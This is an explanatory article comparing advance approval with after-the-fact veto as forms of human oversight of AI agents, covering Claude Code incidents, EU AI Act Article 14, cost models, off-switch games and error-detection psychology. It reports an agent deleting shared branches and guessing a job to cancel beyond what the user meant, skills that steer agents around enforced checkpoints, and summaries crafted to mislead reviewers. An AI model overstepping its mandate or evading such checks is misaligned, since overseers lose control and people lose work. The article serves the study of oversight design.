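# Approving AI actions in advance or vetoing them afterwards: the evidence on two forms of human oversight

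## What approving in advance and vetoing afterwards mean

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person can decide what the system may do or correct what it has done. It takes two basic forms. Under approval in advance, the system proposes a plan or an action and carries it out only if an overseer approves. Under veto afterwards, the system acts by default, and an overseer who sees the result may reject or reverse it. The overseer is traditionally a person, but developers now often use a second AI model instead.

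The two forms require different skills. An approver has to predict from a proposal whether it will go wrong, while someone with a veto has to detect from the result that something has gone wrong. Detecting an error helps only while someone can still repair the damage.

The choice between approving actions in advance and vetoing them afterwards matters most for AI agents, because an agent can rewrite files, send messages or delete data by itself, whereas a chatbot's answer changes nothing until a reader acts on it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions within an environment.

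### One request and four judgement points

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, in which a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". In Git, a version-control program, a branch is a separate line of work on the same code. Programmers keep local branches on their own machines and remote branches on a server the team shares. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to pick out the old ones and issued a command to delete whatever matched. The user may have meant only the local branches.

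An overseer could step into a job like this at four judgement points: the plan, the command, the output and the later consequences.

Suppose the agent had first shown a plan to find and delete the branches that nobody has touched for months. Most users would probably agree, since the plan restates the request, but it leaves out which copies the agent will delete. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument (the part of a command that specifies its target). In another case from Anthropic's log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The plan to cancel the user's job was fine, but the agent had guessed which job that was.

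At the command stage, the overseer sees the exact instruction before it runs. A permission prompt, an agent's request for approval of one action, puts the user at this stage. Someone who knows Git can now see that the deletion will reach the shared server. The pattern is harder to judge, because the overseer has to work out which branches it matches and whether a colleague still needs any of them. The command does not contain that information, and the agent may not have it either. Anthropic lists one such honest mistake among the causes of dangerous actions: an agent wrongly assumes that a branch is its own.

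Once the command has run, the overseer can read the names of the deleted branches instead of interpreting a pattern, and may notice a familiar one. The overseer still has to guess whether anyone will miss that branch. The error becomes obvious later, for example when a colleague comes back from holiday and cannot find two weeks of unfinished work. By then, other people may have built on the changed repository, and the error may no longer be easy to fix.

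Some jobs are harder to divide this way. The agent might have deleted forty branches one at a time over an afternoon, in between other tasks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) deals with agents like this, which take many tiny actions that each carry low stakes but may together have severe effects. Reviewing each action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. The paper argues that intervening on such an agent's actions, live or afterwards, reaches a structural limit, and it looks to oversight that people arrange before deployment. People still make a judgement in advance under this approach, but about a whole class of actions.

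### Before or after what?

The person who reads the list of deleted branches does so after the action but before most of its consequences. "Before" and "after" therefore mean little unless we specify the event they refer to. The same problem arises throughout the training of AI models.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the kind of answer they prefer. Raters judge a finished answer, as in a check afterwards, but they have to predict the effects of following it. For example, someone rating advice on reorganising a database can detect a grammatical slip or a false statement in the text, but never learns what happened to the database. This rating is foresight feedback, because it rests on the rater's forecast of how the advice would turn out. Hindsight feedback is a rating that someone gives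 after seeing real or simulated consequences. A low RLHF rating changes what the model is likely to do next time, but it doesn't reverse anything.

Debate is a proposed method for questions too hard for a judge to settle alone. Two AI models argue for opposing answers, and the judge picks a winner on the strength of the arguments. If the question were whether to run the delete command, a debate might reveal that one branch holds unfinished work. The judge would then know more but would still have to decide before seeing the outcome.

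Either form of oversight can involve a monitor, which is an automated checker, usually a model, that reads an agent's actions or reasoning. A monitor can take the place of a human approver by blocking a deletion before it runs, or it can let the deletion run and flag it for a person, who then decides whether to reverse it. Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides on risky actions for the user, combines elements of both. The checker can refuse to let the agent hand a task to a subordinate agent, but when the results come back, it can only attach a warning.

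### Four differences between the schemes

What the overseer sees depends on when they judge the action and on what the system displays. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's Bedrock Agents, which offers both simple confirmation and a "return of control", where the operator can change the parameters or add context before the action runs. With that second option, a user could have narrowed the deletion to local branches. The same document reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that show reviewers a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action. A summary can also mislead an overseer who inspects results, but that overseer can check the actual state of the repository.

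The default is what happens if the overseer says nothing. Approval in advance leaves the branches in place, so an absent overseer is only a nuisance. Absence is dangerous under veto afterwards because the agent has already deleted them. This advantage of approval weakens if users click yes out of habit, a decline in scrutiny called approval fatigue. It also depends on what enforces the default. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (2026), a study of the instruction packages ("skills") that users add to agents, distinguishes checkpoints enforced by the harness, the software that runs the model's commands, from those that exist only as written instructions. A skill can cancel a written instruction outright, and it can steer an agent around an enforced checkpoint by, for example, telling it to add a "force" option to a command.

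Delay affects different people under the two schemes. With advance approval, the person who wants the work done has to wait. Claude Code originally required approval for every file write and shell command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that users could not start a large task and walk away. Since August 2026, users on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans have started in auto mode instead, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Developers can also reduce the waiting while keeping human approval. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests holding only the action that needs authorization while the agent carries on with steps that do not depend on it.

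Under veto afterwards, the work does not wait for the overseer, so a slow overseer harms someone else, such as a colleague whose branch has disappeared and who may not know that an agent was involved. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) therefore argues that people who never delegated anything to the agent need their own way to challenge what it did. For example, a customer should not need access to an employee's agent console to get a record corrected.

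The remaining difference is reversibility, or how much of an action's harm someone can undo after noticing it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* sorts effects into reversible, compensable, pausable and irreversible ones, and judges an undo by its consequences. Restoring a file on one's own machine does not withdraw a software release that already contained it, and cancelling an action does not erase copies that someone has already made of the data. Anthropic describes the branch deletion as irreversible. That is a cautious reading, because a Git branch is a pointer to saved work, and the branch can be restored as long as someone still has a copy of that work. An overseer reviewing the command would have to know whether a copy survives.

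Developers can use reversibility to decide which actions need checking in advance. Auto mode lets Claude Code edit files inside the project folder without a check, since the user can review those edits through version control, while shell commands and changes outside the folder go to the model that stands in for an approver. *When Agents Act Unwatched* likewise recommends more evidence and independent review beforehand for actions whose effects are harder to repair. But somebody must sort the actions first, and Feng and colleagues list as an open question how an agent can reliably tell which ones are consequential enough to need approval. A scheme that relies on vetoes therefore also depends on an earlier prediction, often made by the developer, that the damage will be repairable.

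### Older names for the same choice

Engineers faced this choice long before language models. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, dealt with the remote operation of underwater vehicles, and their levels of automation became a common vocabulary for dividing work between people and computers. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) reproduces a ten-step version from the American Bureau of Shipping. On the lowest step the computer offers no help, and on the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. Three steps near the middle bear on oversight:

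- the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves;
- the computer gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion, then carries it out;
- the computer acts and then informs the human.

A British code of practice for small unmanned vessels, in the same volume, has matching levels. A vessel under "Directed" control acts only if the operator commands or permits it. Under "Delegated" control, it declares an intention, and the operator has a certain time to object before it acts. Under "Monitored" control, it decides, acts and reports. But the certification agency Bureau Veritas uses "human delegated" for a level at which the human must confirm decisions. If the operator stays silent, a "delegated" vessel therefore proceeds under the British code but waits under the Bureau Veritas guidance, so the label is not a reliable guide to a scheme's default.

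The British "Delegated" level is a veto window, which falls between approving in advance and vetoing afterwards. The overseer judges an intended action and has to predict its effects, as an approver does, but the action goes ahead unless the overseer objects. If the objection comes in time, there is nothing to repair. In the branch example, the agent would post the list of names and announce that it will delete the branches in an hour. This could work well if the colleague with unfinished work sees the message. If the colleague is asleep, the agent will delete the branches without anyone having consented.

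Another compromise lets the agent act but holds back the effects. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes post-execution review, in which the agent acts and presents the results for inspection before committing them or continuing. A coding agent that works in a private copy of the code is one example. The overseer judges the actual result, and the changes don't affect the rest of the team until the overseer accepts them.

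Informing the human after an AI acts is weaker oversight than a veto afterwards, unless the human can also reverse the action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* calls it notification rather than control when an agent asks only after doing something irreversible.

Feng and colleagues offer a newer vocabulary for agents, which names five user roles in order of increasing agent autonomy: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to ask before each step. At the approver level, the agent contacts the user only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or a consequential action that needs a signature. It displays its plan but doesn't seek comments on it. An agent that needs approval for every action belongs much lower on the scale, near the operator.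 The observer can read activity logs and stop all activity with an emergency off-switch, but cannot reject a single output. None of the five roles is purely a veto afterwards. The consultant comes nearest, since a consultant may pause the agent and request changes to work it has already done.

### Both schemes in Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including some used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. A coding agent tidying a repository would not ordinarily be classed as high-risk. A single article of the Act combines approval in advance with vetoes afterwards.

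*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026, obliges providers to build systems that people can effectively oversee during use. Overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Disregarding an output means declining to act on it, so it happens before any action, while reversing happens afterwards. The Act grants these powers "as appropriate and proportionate". The general provision does not say what must happen if the overseer uses none of them, so on its face a system that acts unless someone stops it could comply.

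The Act does set a default for remote biometric identification. The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may not act or make a decision on the basis of an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in Recital 73 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that an incorrect match can have significant consequences for people. The recital allows the two to come from one organisation or several, and one of them may be the person who operates the system. They check the identification after the system has made it and before the deployer acts on it. A large exception covers law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where the rule does not apply if it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. The rule may therefore not apply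 in some of the cases where a false match could lead to an arrest.

How the general powers would work for agents is still open to interpretation. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that agents capable of irreversible actions need confirmation prompts before high-impact steps, and undo functions where technically feasible. It also takes up a warning from Fink's legal analysis of Article 14 that the human overseer could become a "liability sponge", someone blamed for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

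These obligations do not apply yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk systems in Annex III of the Act, including biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI inside products that other EU safety rules already cover. The Annex III date had been 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed it.

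## What theory predicts about cost and error

Article 14 allows both approval in advance and vetoes afterwards but gives no rule for choosing between them. The simple arithmetic model below illustrates what the choice depends on. Its numbers are invented, and it does not come from a published study.

### When a veto averts more harm than approval

Suppose every harmful action does the same amount of damage. An approver recognises a share *a* of the harmful actions from the proposals and stops them. A reviewer who sees the results recognises a share *b* of them, and can undo a fraction *r* of the harm that each one did. Approval then averts a share *a* of the total harm, while a veto averts *b* × *r*. The veto averts more only when

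*b* × *r* > *a*

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 20 are harmful and cost $500 each, or $10,000 in total. An approver catches 60% of the harmful actions before they happen. A reviewer catches 80% afterwards and can undo 70% of the damage from those. The veto therefore averts 56% of the harm, compared with 60% for approval, even though the reviewer catches more errors. The veto would avert more than approval if the reviewer could undo more than 75% of the damage. If the approver caught 85% of harmful actions, approval would avert more harm even if the reviewer could undo all the damage from the actions caught, because the reviewer would still miss 20% of them.

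The timing of the review affects both *b* and *r*, usually in opposite directions. Immediately after a deletion, a reviewer might notice half of the errors and be able to undo 90% of the harm from those errors, so the veto averts 45% of the total harm. A day later, the reviewer might notice 80% of the errors and be able to undo 70% of the harm, so the veto averts 56%. After a month, nearly every error is apparent, but if only a fifth of the harm can still be undone, the veto averts less than 20%.

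Oversight also costs money, and overseers sometimes stop harmless actions. Assume that reading a proposal costs $1 and reading a result costs 50 cents, because the result is easier to understand. The approver wrongly refuses 50 harmless actions and the reviewer wrongly reverses 20, and each mistake wastes $10 of work.

| | Approval | Veto | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | $6,000 | $5,600 | $8,240 |
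| Cost of reviewing | $1,000 | $500 | about $1,470 |
| Harmless work lost | $500 | $200 | about $690 |
| Net benefit | $4,500 | $4,900 | about $6,080 |

If each harmful action costs $500, the veto now beats approval, although it prevents less harm. Approval would be better again if each harmful action cost more than $1,000. If each cost only $100, approval would cost more than it saved, and a veto alone would be the best choice.

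The last column assumes that the two overseers' misses are independent, so the reviewer is as likely to catch a harmful action that the approver missed as any other. The harm that remains is then (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b* × *r*), or 17.6% of the total. In practice, the two may tend to miss the same actions. Someone who doesn't know that a colleague is using a branch will overlook the problem both when approving the delete command and when reviewing the list of deleted branches. If the approver also missed everything the reviewer misses, the two checks together avert 74% of the harm instead of 82.4%.

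*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contains a similar cost model for deciding how many of an agent's actions a person should review. It compares the cost of a review with the expected harm of an unreviewed action, which grows as more actions go unreviewed because errors feed into later actions. The lowest-cost policy is to review about a fifth of the actions when the expected harm is a third of the review cost, 92% when it is 80% of the review cost, and all of them once it exceeds the review cost. These values illustrate a conceptual model and are not estimates from data. The model also assumes that reviewed actions cause no harm. If an approver caught only 60% of the harm and errors did not propagate, the expected harm would have to exceed the review cost by two-thirds before reviewing reduced the total cost.

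### Why results may be easier to check than proposals

Experiments with people supervising agents have measured some catch rates, but there is also a general argument for expecting *b* to be higher than *a*. In *GoEx*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that people who approve an AI model's code before it runs have to understand the code, which is notoriously difficult. They argue that checking what the code did is often much easier. They compare this to baking, where tasting the cake is probably better than checking the recipe.

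Patil and colleagues say this argument holds only if the user can undo what the agent did or, failing that, can be confident that the damage is limited, which they call damage confinement. In the model above, the ability to undo actions raises *r*. Confinement doesn't change whether *b* × *r* exceeds *a*, but it reduces the harm each bad action can do, which makes the form of review that takes less work more attractive.

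GoEx is also software that runs actions proposed by a language model and tries to meet both conditions. It offers two kinds of undo for a database. In the first, the model writes a second command that should reverse the original one, and GoEx tests the pair on a small mock-up of the database. The second uses the database's own transactions to make the change provisionally and complete it only when the user approves. This guarantees that the user can go back, but it slows performance. Because the change needs the user's approval to become final, the second method is a form of post-execution review and no longer a pure veto.

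For files, GoEx uses Git to keep earlier versions. For online services such as Slack, it looks up a known reverse command or has the model write one. To limit damage, it gives the agent only the passwords and keys that a request seems to need, so a request to send a Slack message would unlock Slack but not the user's bank. GoEx identifies the services needed by searching the request for their names. This test is crude, but developers can replace it.

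The argument fails most clearly when nobody can undo the action. Patil and colleagues give the example of an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong person. The user would recognise the mistake immediately in the sent folder, so *b* is close to one, but *r* is close to zero. Confinement can help by letting the agent read email without sending it, but then the agent cannot do the job.

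An undo command written by a language model may also be wrong. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the command is not guaranteed to work, and accept that the model may get each new kind of reversal wrong once before the software records the failure. That first failure could cause serious damage.

Other results are hard to judge by looking at them. Patil and colleagues concede that for an audit report it may be better to check the process, since a finished report can look convincing whether or not anyone examined the accounts. *When Agents Act Unwatched* notes a related problem: in a long task, a short summary can hide the step where the agent took the decisive action. The agent may also have written the explanation and the validation that the reviewer relies on. Checking the result is then quick, but *b* may be low.

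Patil and colleagues did not test with users whether results were easier to check. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) made a related comparison with AI models as the overseers. Four models each tried to repair 62 failed runs of an office agent, once from a recording of the whole run and once live, by replacing an action just before it became irreversible. One model did clearly worse live, by 14.5 percentage points, and there was no clear difference for the other three. The comparison favours hindsight because the models working from recordings knew that the run had failed, so they did not have to notice the failure, and because the researchers could restore the earlier state perfectly, which corresponds to an *r* of one.

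### The off-switch game

The calculations so far assume that the agent will accept being stopped. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent would have a reason to. In the game, a robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for a human to either allow it or switch the robot off. Despite the name, this is approval in advance, because the human decides before any harm has happened.

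The robot's proposed action has a value *U* to the human, which may be positive or negative. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain of *U*, which the human knows. Acting immediately is worth the expected value E[*U*], and switching off is worth zero, so the best the robot can do alone is max(E[*U*], 0). If the robot waits for the human to decide, a rational human allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Waiting is never worse than deciding alone, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

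For example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting alone is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for a perfect overseer is worth 6, since the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. If the overseer misjudges good and bad actions 20% of the time each, the value drops to 4. At an error rate of 40% it is 2, so the overseer adds nothing. The value is also 2 if the overseer approves everything, before counting the time spent approving.

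Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a milder model of human error, in which people mostly make mistakes when little is at stake. The human allows the action with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means more random decisions. If the robot's belief about *U* is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

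Here π′(*U*) measures how much more willing the human becomes to allow the action as its value rises, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human responds to what is at stake. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because its estimate of what it should do is roughly right and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

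An overconfident agent is hard to correct, but an underconfident one achieves less for its user, and in the simulations this loss was larger when the agent had more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot make an agent safe just by making it as uncertain as possible.

The numerical example can be changed slightly to model a veto, in which the robot acts first and a reviewer who errs 10% of the time reverses the bad results. If the reviewer can undo 70% of the harm, the veto is worth 3.92, just below the 4 from an approver who errs 20% of the time. At 80%, it is worth 4.28. As in the first model, the reviewer's greater accuracy makes the veto better than approval only if enough of the harm can be undone.

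Later work examined how far the original result depends on its assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solved the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and found that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* questions the assumptions that the game happens once, that the human is rational and that asking the human has no downside. ("CIRL", cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the game, and "corrigibility" means willingness to accept correction.) In the example, an overseer who errs 20% of the time improves the outcome by 2, so if an interruption worsens it by more than 2, even a fully cooperative agent should act without asking.

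*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an agent might not defer because it doesn't value learning what people want, or because it doubts that waiting would teach it their actual preferences. The off-switch game also assumes that the agent already wants what is best for the human, but training an agent on people's approval may give it other incentives.

The human in the original game has all the information the robot has, which is seldom true of someone answering a permission prompt. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. In one of its examples, a user wants to delete some files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant can detect which version the deletion code is written for. The four combinations are equally likely. Code that matches the system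 has a payoff of 3 on version 1.0 and 5 on version 2.0. Code for version 1.0 fails harmlessly on version 2.0, with a payoff of -1, but code for version 2.0 crashes a computer running version 1.0, with a payoff of -5.

If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to say yes on version 2.0 and no on version 1.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair do better, with an average of 1.75, if the assistant runs the old code without asking and requests approval only for the new code, because the old code can never do much damage. So even when the assistant shares the user's goals and the user is perfectly rational, the assistant should sometimes bypass approval.

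The assistant gains by acting alone only because the user cannot see which code it has. If the assistant could tell the user, the user would approve exactly the two matching combinations, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that if the agent can communicate everything it has observed, the human can safely make every decision. Partial communication is less dependable and can even lead the agent to defer less often. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) studies a similar case, in which an agent that has read a codebase knows of ways its proposal could fail that its supervisor cannot see.

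### How errors accumulate over many steps

The off-switch game involves one decision, but an agent may take dozens of steps to finish a job. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the game to many steps. At each step, the agent chooses whether to act or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust the agent or oversee it. Even small error rates matter over many steps. If an agent has a 2% chance of making an error at each step, and the errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without one. At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of an error-free run falls below half at 69 steps, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026).

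An approver who caught 80% of these errors would cut the rate from 2% to 0.4% per step and raise the share of error-free 50-step runs to about 82%. Each run would require 50 approvals. A single check at the end would take much less attention, but 64% of runs would contain an error, and the reviewer would have to find it.

Real errors are not independent, and researchers disagree about how the risk changes during a task. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggested that an agent's risk of failure might be roughly constant for each minute the task would take a person. Doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success, so an agent that succeeds 70% of the time would succeed 49% of the time on a task twice as long. Ord withdrew this hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after Gus Hamilton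 found that the estimated failure rate fell during a task for every AI model he examined. On this view, simple compounding underestimates success on very long tasks and overestimates it on short ones.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) showed that the data cannot support that conclusion either. A mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. Zhao also ran four experiments with two open models and found that asking for twice as many steps lowered accuracy on the first steps, which were the same in both versions. The longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. An error rate measured on short tasks may therefore be too low for long ones.

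*Beyond pass@1* (2026), which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, also found cases where success fell faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, which would imply about 33% on tasks four times as long if errors were independent. The actual rate was 22.2%, probably because an agent that has made a wrong assumption tends to keep acting on it. However, three of the strongest models still succeeded at least 79% of the time on the longest tasks. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) therefore treats independent compounding as a useful starting assumption, not an established law. An early check is worth more than the simple calculation implies if errors persist, but it may only waste time if the agent corrects itself.

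### Where to put the checks in a long task

An agent can pause at intervals for the user to confirm its work so far, which is a middle option between approving every step and checking only the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out where those pauses should go. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on five tasks each, and saw a recurring four-stage cycle. The user confirms whether the current result looks right. If it doesn't, the user diagnoses the problem by going through the steps from the beginning, then corrects the first wrong one, and the agent redoes the work from there.

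Their model estimates the time this cycle takes. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the next check comes after step *j*. The expected time to finish the task is

T(*i*, *j*) = confirm(*j*) + P(no error) × V(*j*) + Σ P(first error at *m*) × [diagnose(*i*+1 to *m*) + correct(*m*) + redo(*m* to *j*) + V(*m*−1)]

The sum covers every step *m* from *i*+1 to *j* where the first error could occur. V(*j*) is the shortest expected time to finish from a verified step *j* if the later checks are in the best places. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of no error is *p*^(*j* − *i*).

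For example, suppose the user checked step 4 and next checks step 8, and the agent went wrong at step 6. The user confirms that something is wrong, inspects steps 5 and 6, and explains the correction. The agent then repeats steps 6, 7 and 8. This would take a minute in the shopping task that Zhou and colleagues used later, where each repeated step took 20 seconds. The calculation continues from step 5, the last step known to be correct, because the repeated steps could fail too. An algorithm finds the best schedule by starting at the final step, which always has a check, and working backwards.

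The fastest schedule of checks depends heavily on the agent's accuracy. In simulations of a 16-step image-editing task, it had a check after nearly every step when accuracy was 70% or lower. The number of checks fell quickly as accuracy rose above 80%, and at 99% only the final check remained. The fastest schedule also had fewer checks when confirmations took longer, and more where unreliable steps were clustered.

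Zhou and colleagues then tested the schedules on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing online shopping, image editing and the cooking game *Overcooked*. Each participant did every kind of task twice, once with intermediate checks and once with a check only at the end, and the error was in the same place both times. Intermediate checks reduced the average time by 13.54%, from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. With these checks, participants confirmed more often, but each confirmation took 38% less time because there were fewer steps to consider.

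Almost all the time saved came from cases where the agent went wrong near the start, in which intermediate checks cut the time by about 29%. The checks made little difference for errors in the middle and added 4.5% to the time for late errors.

These figures probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use. Each participant had only one trial without an error, and it was not part of the paired comparison. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would have no errors, and in those runs extra checks can only add time. Some newer agents are also more accurate. In Canale and Soulis's tests, Qwen 3.8 Flash, a small model, completed 92% of a set of customer-refund tasks at the first attempt. The experiment also had no condition in which people approved every action, so it supports intermediate checks over a single final one but provides little evidence about permission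 prompts.

The model assumes that users always recognise an error when they check, and that the agent can always redo the work. In the first calculation's terms, *b* and *r* are both one, and a mistake only wastes time. The first assumption failed in the study of eight people, who missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. The second matters more as agents improve. A 16-step task at 99% accuracy per step would get a single check at the end, yet about 15% of runs would contain an error by then. If the agent had permanently deleted a file, repeating the step would not restore it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future schedules could include mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears.

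## Psychology experiments on predicting and spotting errors

Zhou and colleagues' model assumes that users who check an agent's work always notice an error. Psychologists have measured for decades how often people notice errors and how well they predict them. Participants in these experiments mostly judged homework, X-rays and letters on a screen, so the findings apply to AI oversight only by analogy.

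### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory grew out of work on radar, where an operator had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise. An overseer has a similar problem, because some harmless actions look suspicious and some harmful ones look fine. In the theory, how well the overseer does depends on sensitivity and a threshold. Sensitivity is how different harmful and harmless actions look to the overseer, and it rises with better information or more skill. The threshold, or criterion, is how suspicious an action has to look before the overseer calls it wrong. A lower threshold catches more harmful actions but also stops more harmless ones.

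If both kinds of impression follow normal distributions with the same spread, sensitivity is

*d*′ = z(share of harmful actions stopped) − z(share of harmless actions stopped)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations. In the first cost example, the approver caught 60% of the harmful actions and wrongly refused 50 of the 980 harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of 1.9. The reviewer caught 80% and wrongly reversed 20, for a *d*′ of 2.9. That reviewer really was better at telling good actions from bad. The 80% alone would not have shown this, since the approver could also have caught 80% by refusing about 145 harmless actions instead of 50. Catch rates for approval and veto are therefore hard to compare unless the researchers also report false alarms.

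The best threshold depends on how rare the errors are and what each kind of mistake costs. The overseer should object when the evidence favours "harmful" over "harmless" by a ratio of at least

β = [P(harmless) / P(harmful)] × [cost of stopping a harmless action / cost of missing a harmful one]

If half of all actions are harmful and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, β is 1, and an overseer with a *d*′ of 2 catches 84% of the harmful actions and stops 16% of the harmless ones. If only 20 in 1,000 actions are harmful, an overseer with the same *d*′ makes the fewest mistakes by raising β to 49, because nearly all actions are now harmless. The overseer then catches about 3 of the 20 harmful actions and stops about 2 of the 980 harmless ones. That makes about 18 mistakes in total, compared with about 159 at the old threshold.

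Unequal costs can reverse this. If missing a harmful action costs $500 and stopping a harmless one costs $10, β falls back to 0.98. The overseer should catch about 17 of the 20 harmful actions and accept about 158 false alarms. This saves far more money, even though nine out of ten objections are wrong. But an overseer who puts up with the interruptions but does not pay for the damage has a reason to drift towards the higher threshold.

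### Predicting how a plan will turn out

An approver has to imagine how a proposal could fail, and people do little of this when they plan their own work. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would submit their honours theses. The students predicted 33.9 days on average and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by the date they had given. Fewer than half finished even by the date they predicted on the assumption that everything would go as badly as it possibly could. The planning fallacy is people's confidence that their own project will run to plan, even though they know that most similar projects have run late.

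In another of their studies, 78 students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a piece of schoolwork. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might get in the way, and 1% were memories of past problems. The students were 84% sure of meeting their predictions, and 44% of them did.

Their predictions were still informative, since students in the thesis study who predicted a later date tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77. They could tell slow projects from fast ones but put all the dates too early, which is more like a misplaced threshold than a lack of sensitivity. In a later study, Buehler and colleagues removed the optimism by having students describe how long past assignments had taken and then connect that history to the new one. With this exercise, 60% finished by the predicted time, compared with 29% of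 a control group. The typical prediction was no more accurate, however. Some students had become too pessimistic, which balanced out those who were still too optimistic.

The most relevant study asked 123 observers to predict when other students would finish a computer assignment, since overseers also usually judge someone else's plan. The students expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8, while the observers predicted 8.5. The observers were about four times as likely as the students to think of possible problems, yet their average error was slightly larger, though not significantly. Observers who read only a student's thoughts about the assignment were a little more optimistic than those who saw how late the student usually finished. This suggests that an approver should see an agent's past failures as well as its plan, but the difference was small and only marginally significant.

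Later researchers have found that people underestimate completion times for many personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, which tests another remedy. All of this research concerns how long a task will take. Predicting whether a command will destroy something is a different kind of forecast, and an outsider may lack the technical knowledge to make it.

### Imagining that the plan has already failed

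A premortem is an exercise in which a team assumes that its project has failed and writes down the reasons. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in *Performing a project premortem* (Harvard Business Review, 2007). Klein cited a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington, and wrote that imagining an event had already happened improved the "ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Advocates of premortems often repeat this figure.

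According to Collins, in *The premortem*, the 1989 study by Mitchell and colleagues found that people who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. The study did not assess whether the reasons were any good. A longer list could include the real danger, but it could also include more false alarms.

Later experiments come closer to testing whether premortems help people predict errors. Collins describes one by Gallop and Bischoff (2016), in which 101 experienced programme managers and engineers worked in small teams on a plan to add a new fuse to a torpedo, a scenario taken from a real project. Some teams brainstormed and others held a premortem, for 45 minutes each. A panel of senior academics then scored the risks without knowing which technique each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that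 were both creative and plausible, and were better at naming the rare, serious problems that the people on the real project had missed. Because those problems had actually happened, naming them is better evidence of error prediction than a count of reasons.

*Improving Planning* (2017), a thesis, tested whether premortems changed what people did. Teams drawn from 52 Army cadets committed fewer fouls in field exercises when they used a premortem than when they used a standard military review, and they took no longer. Two other experiments compared premortems with imagining the worst case. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons and solutions in the experiment with 72 people, but the premortem produced more reasons in the one with 82.

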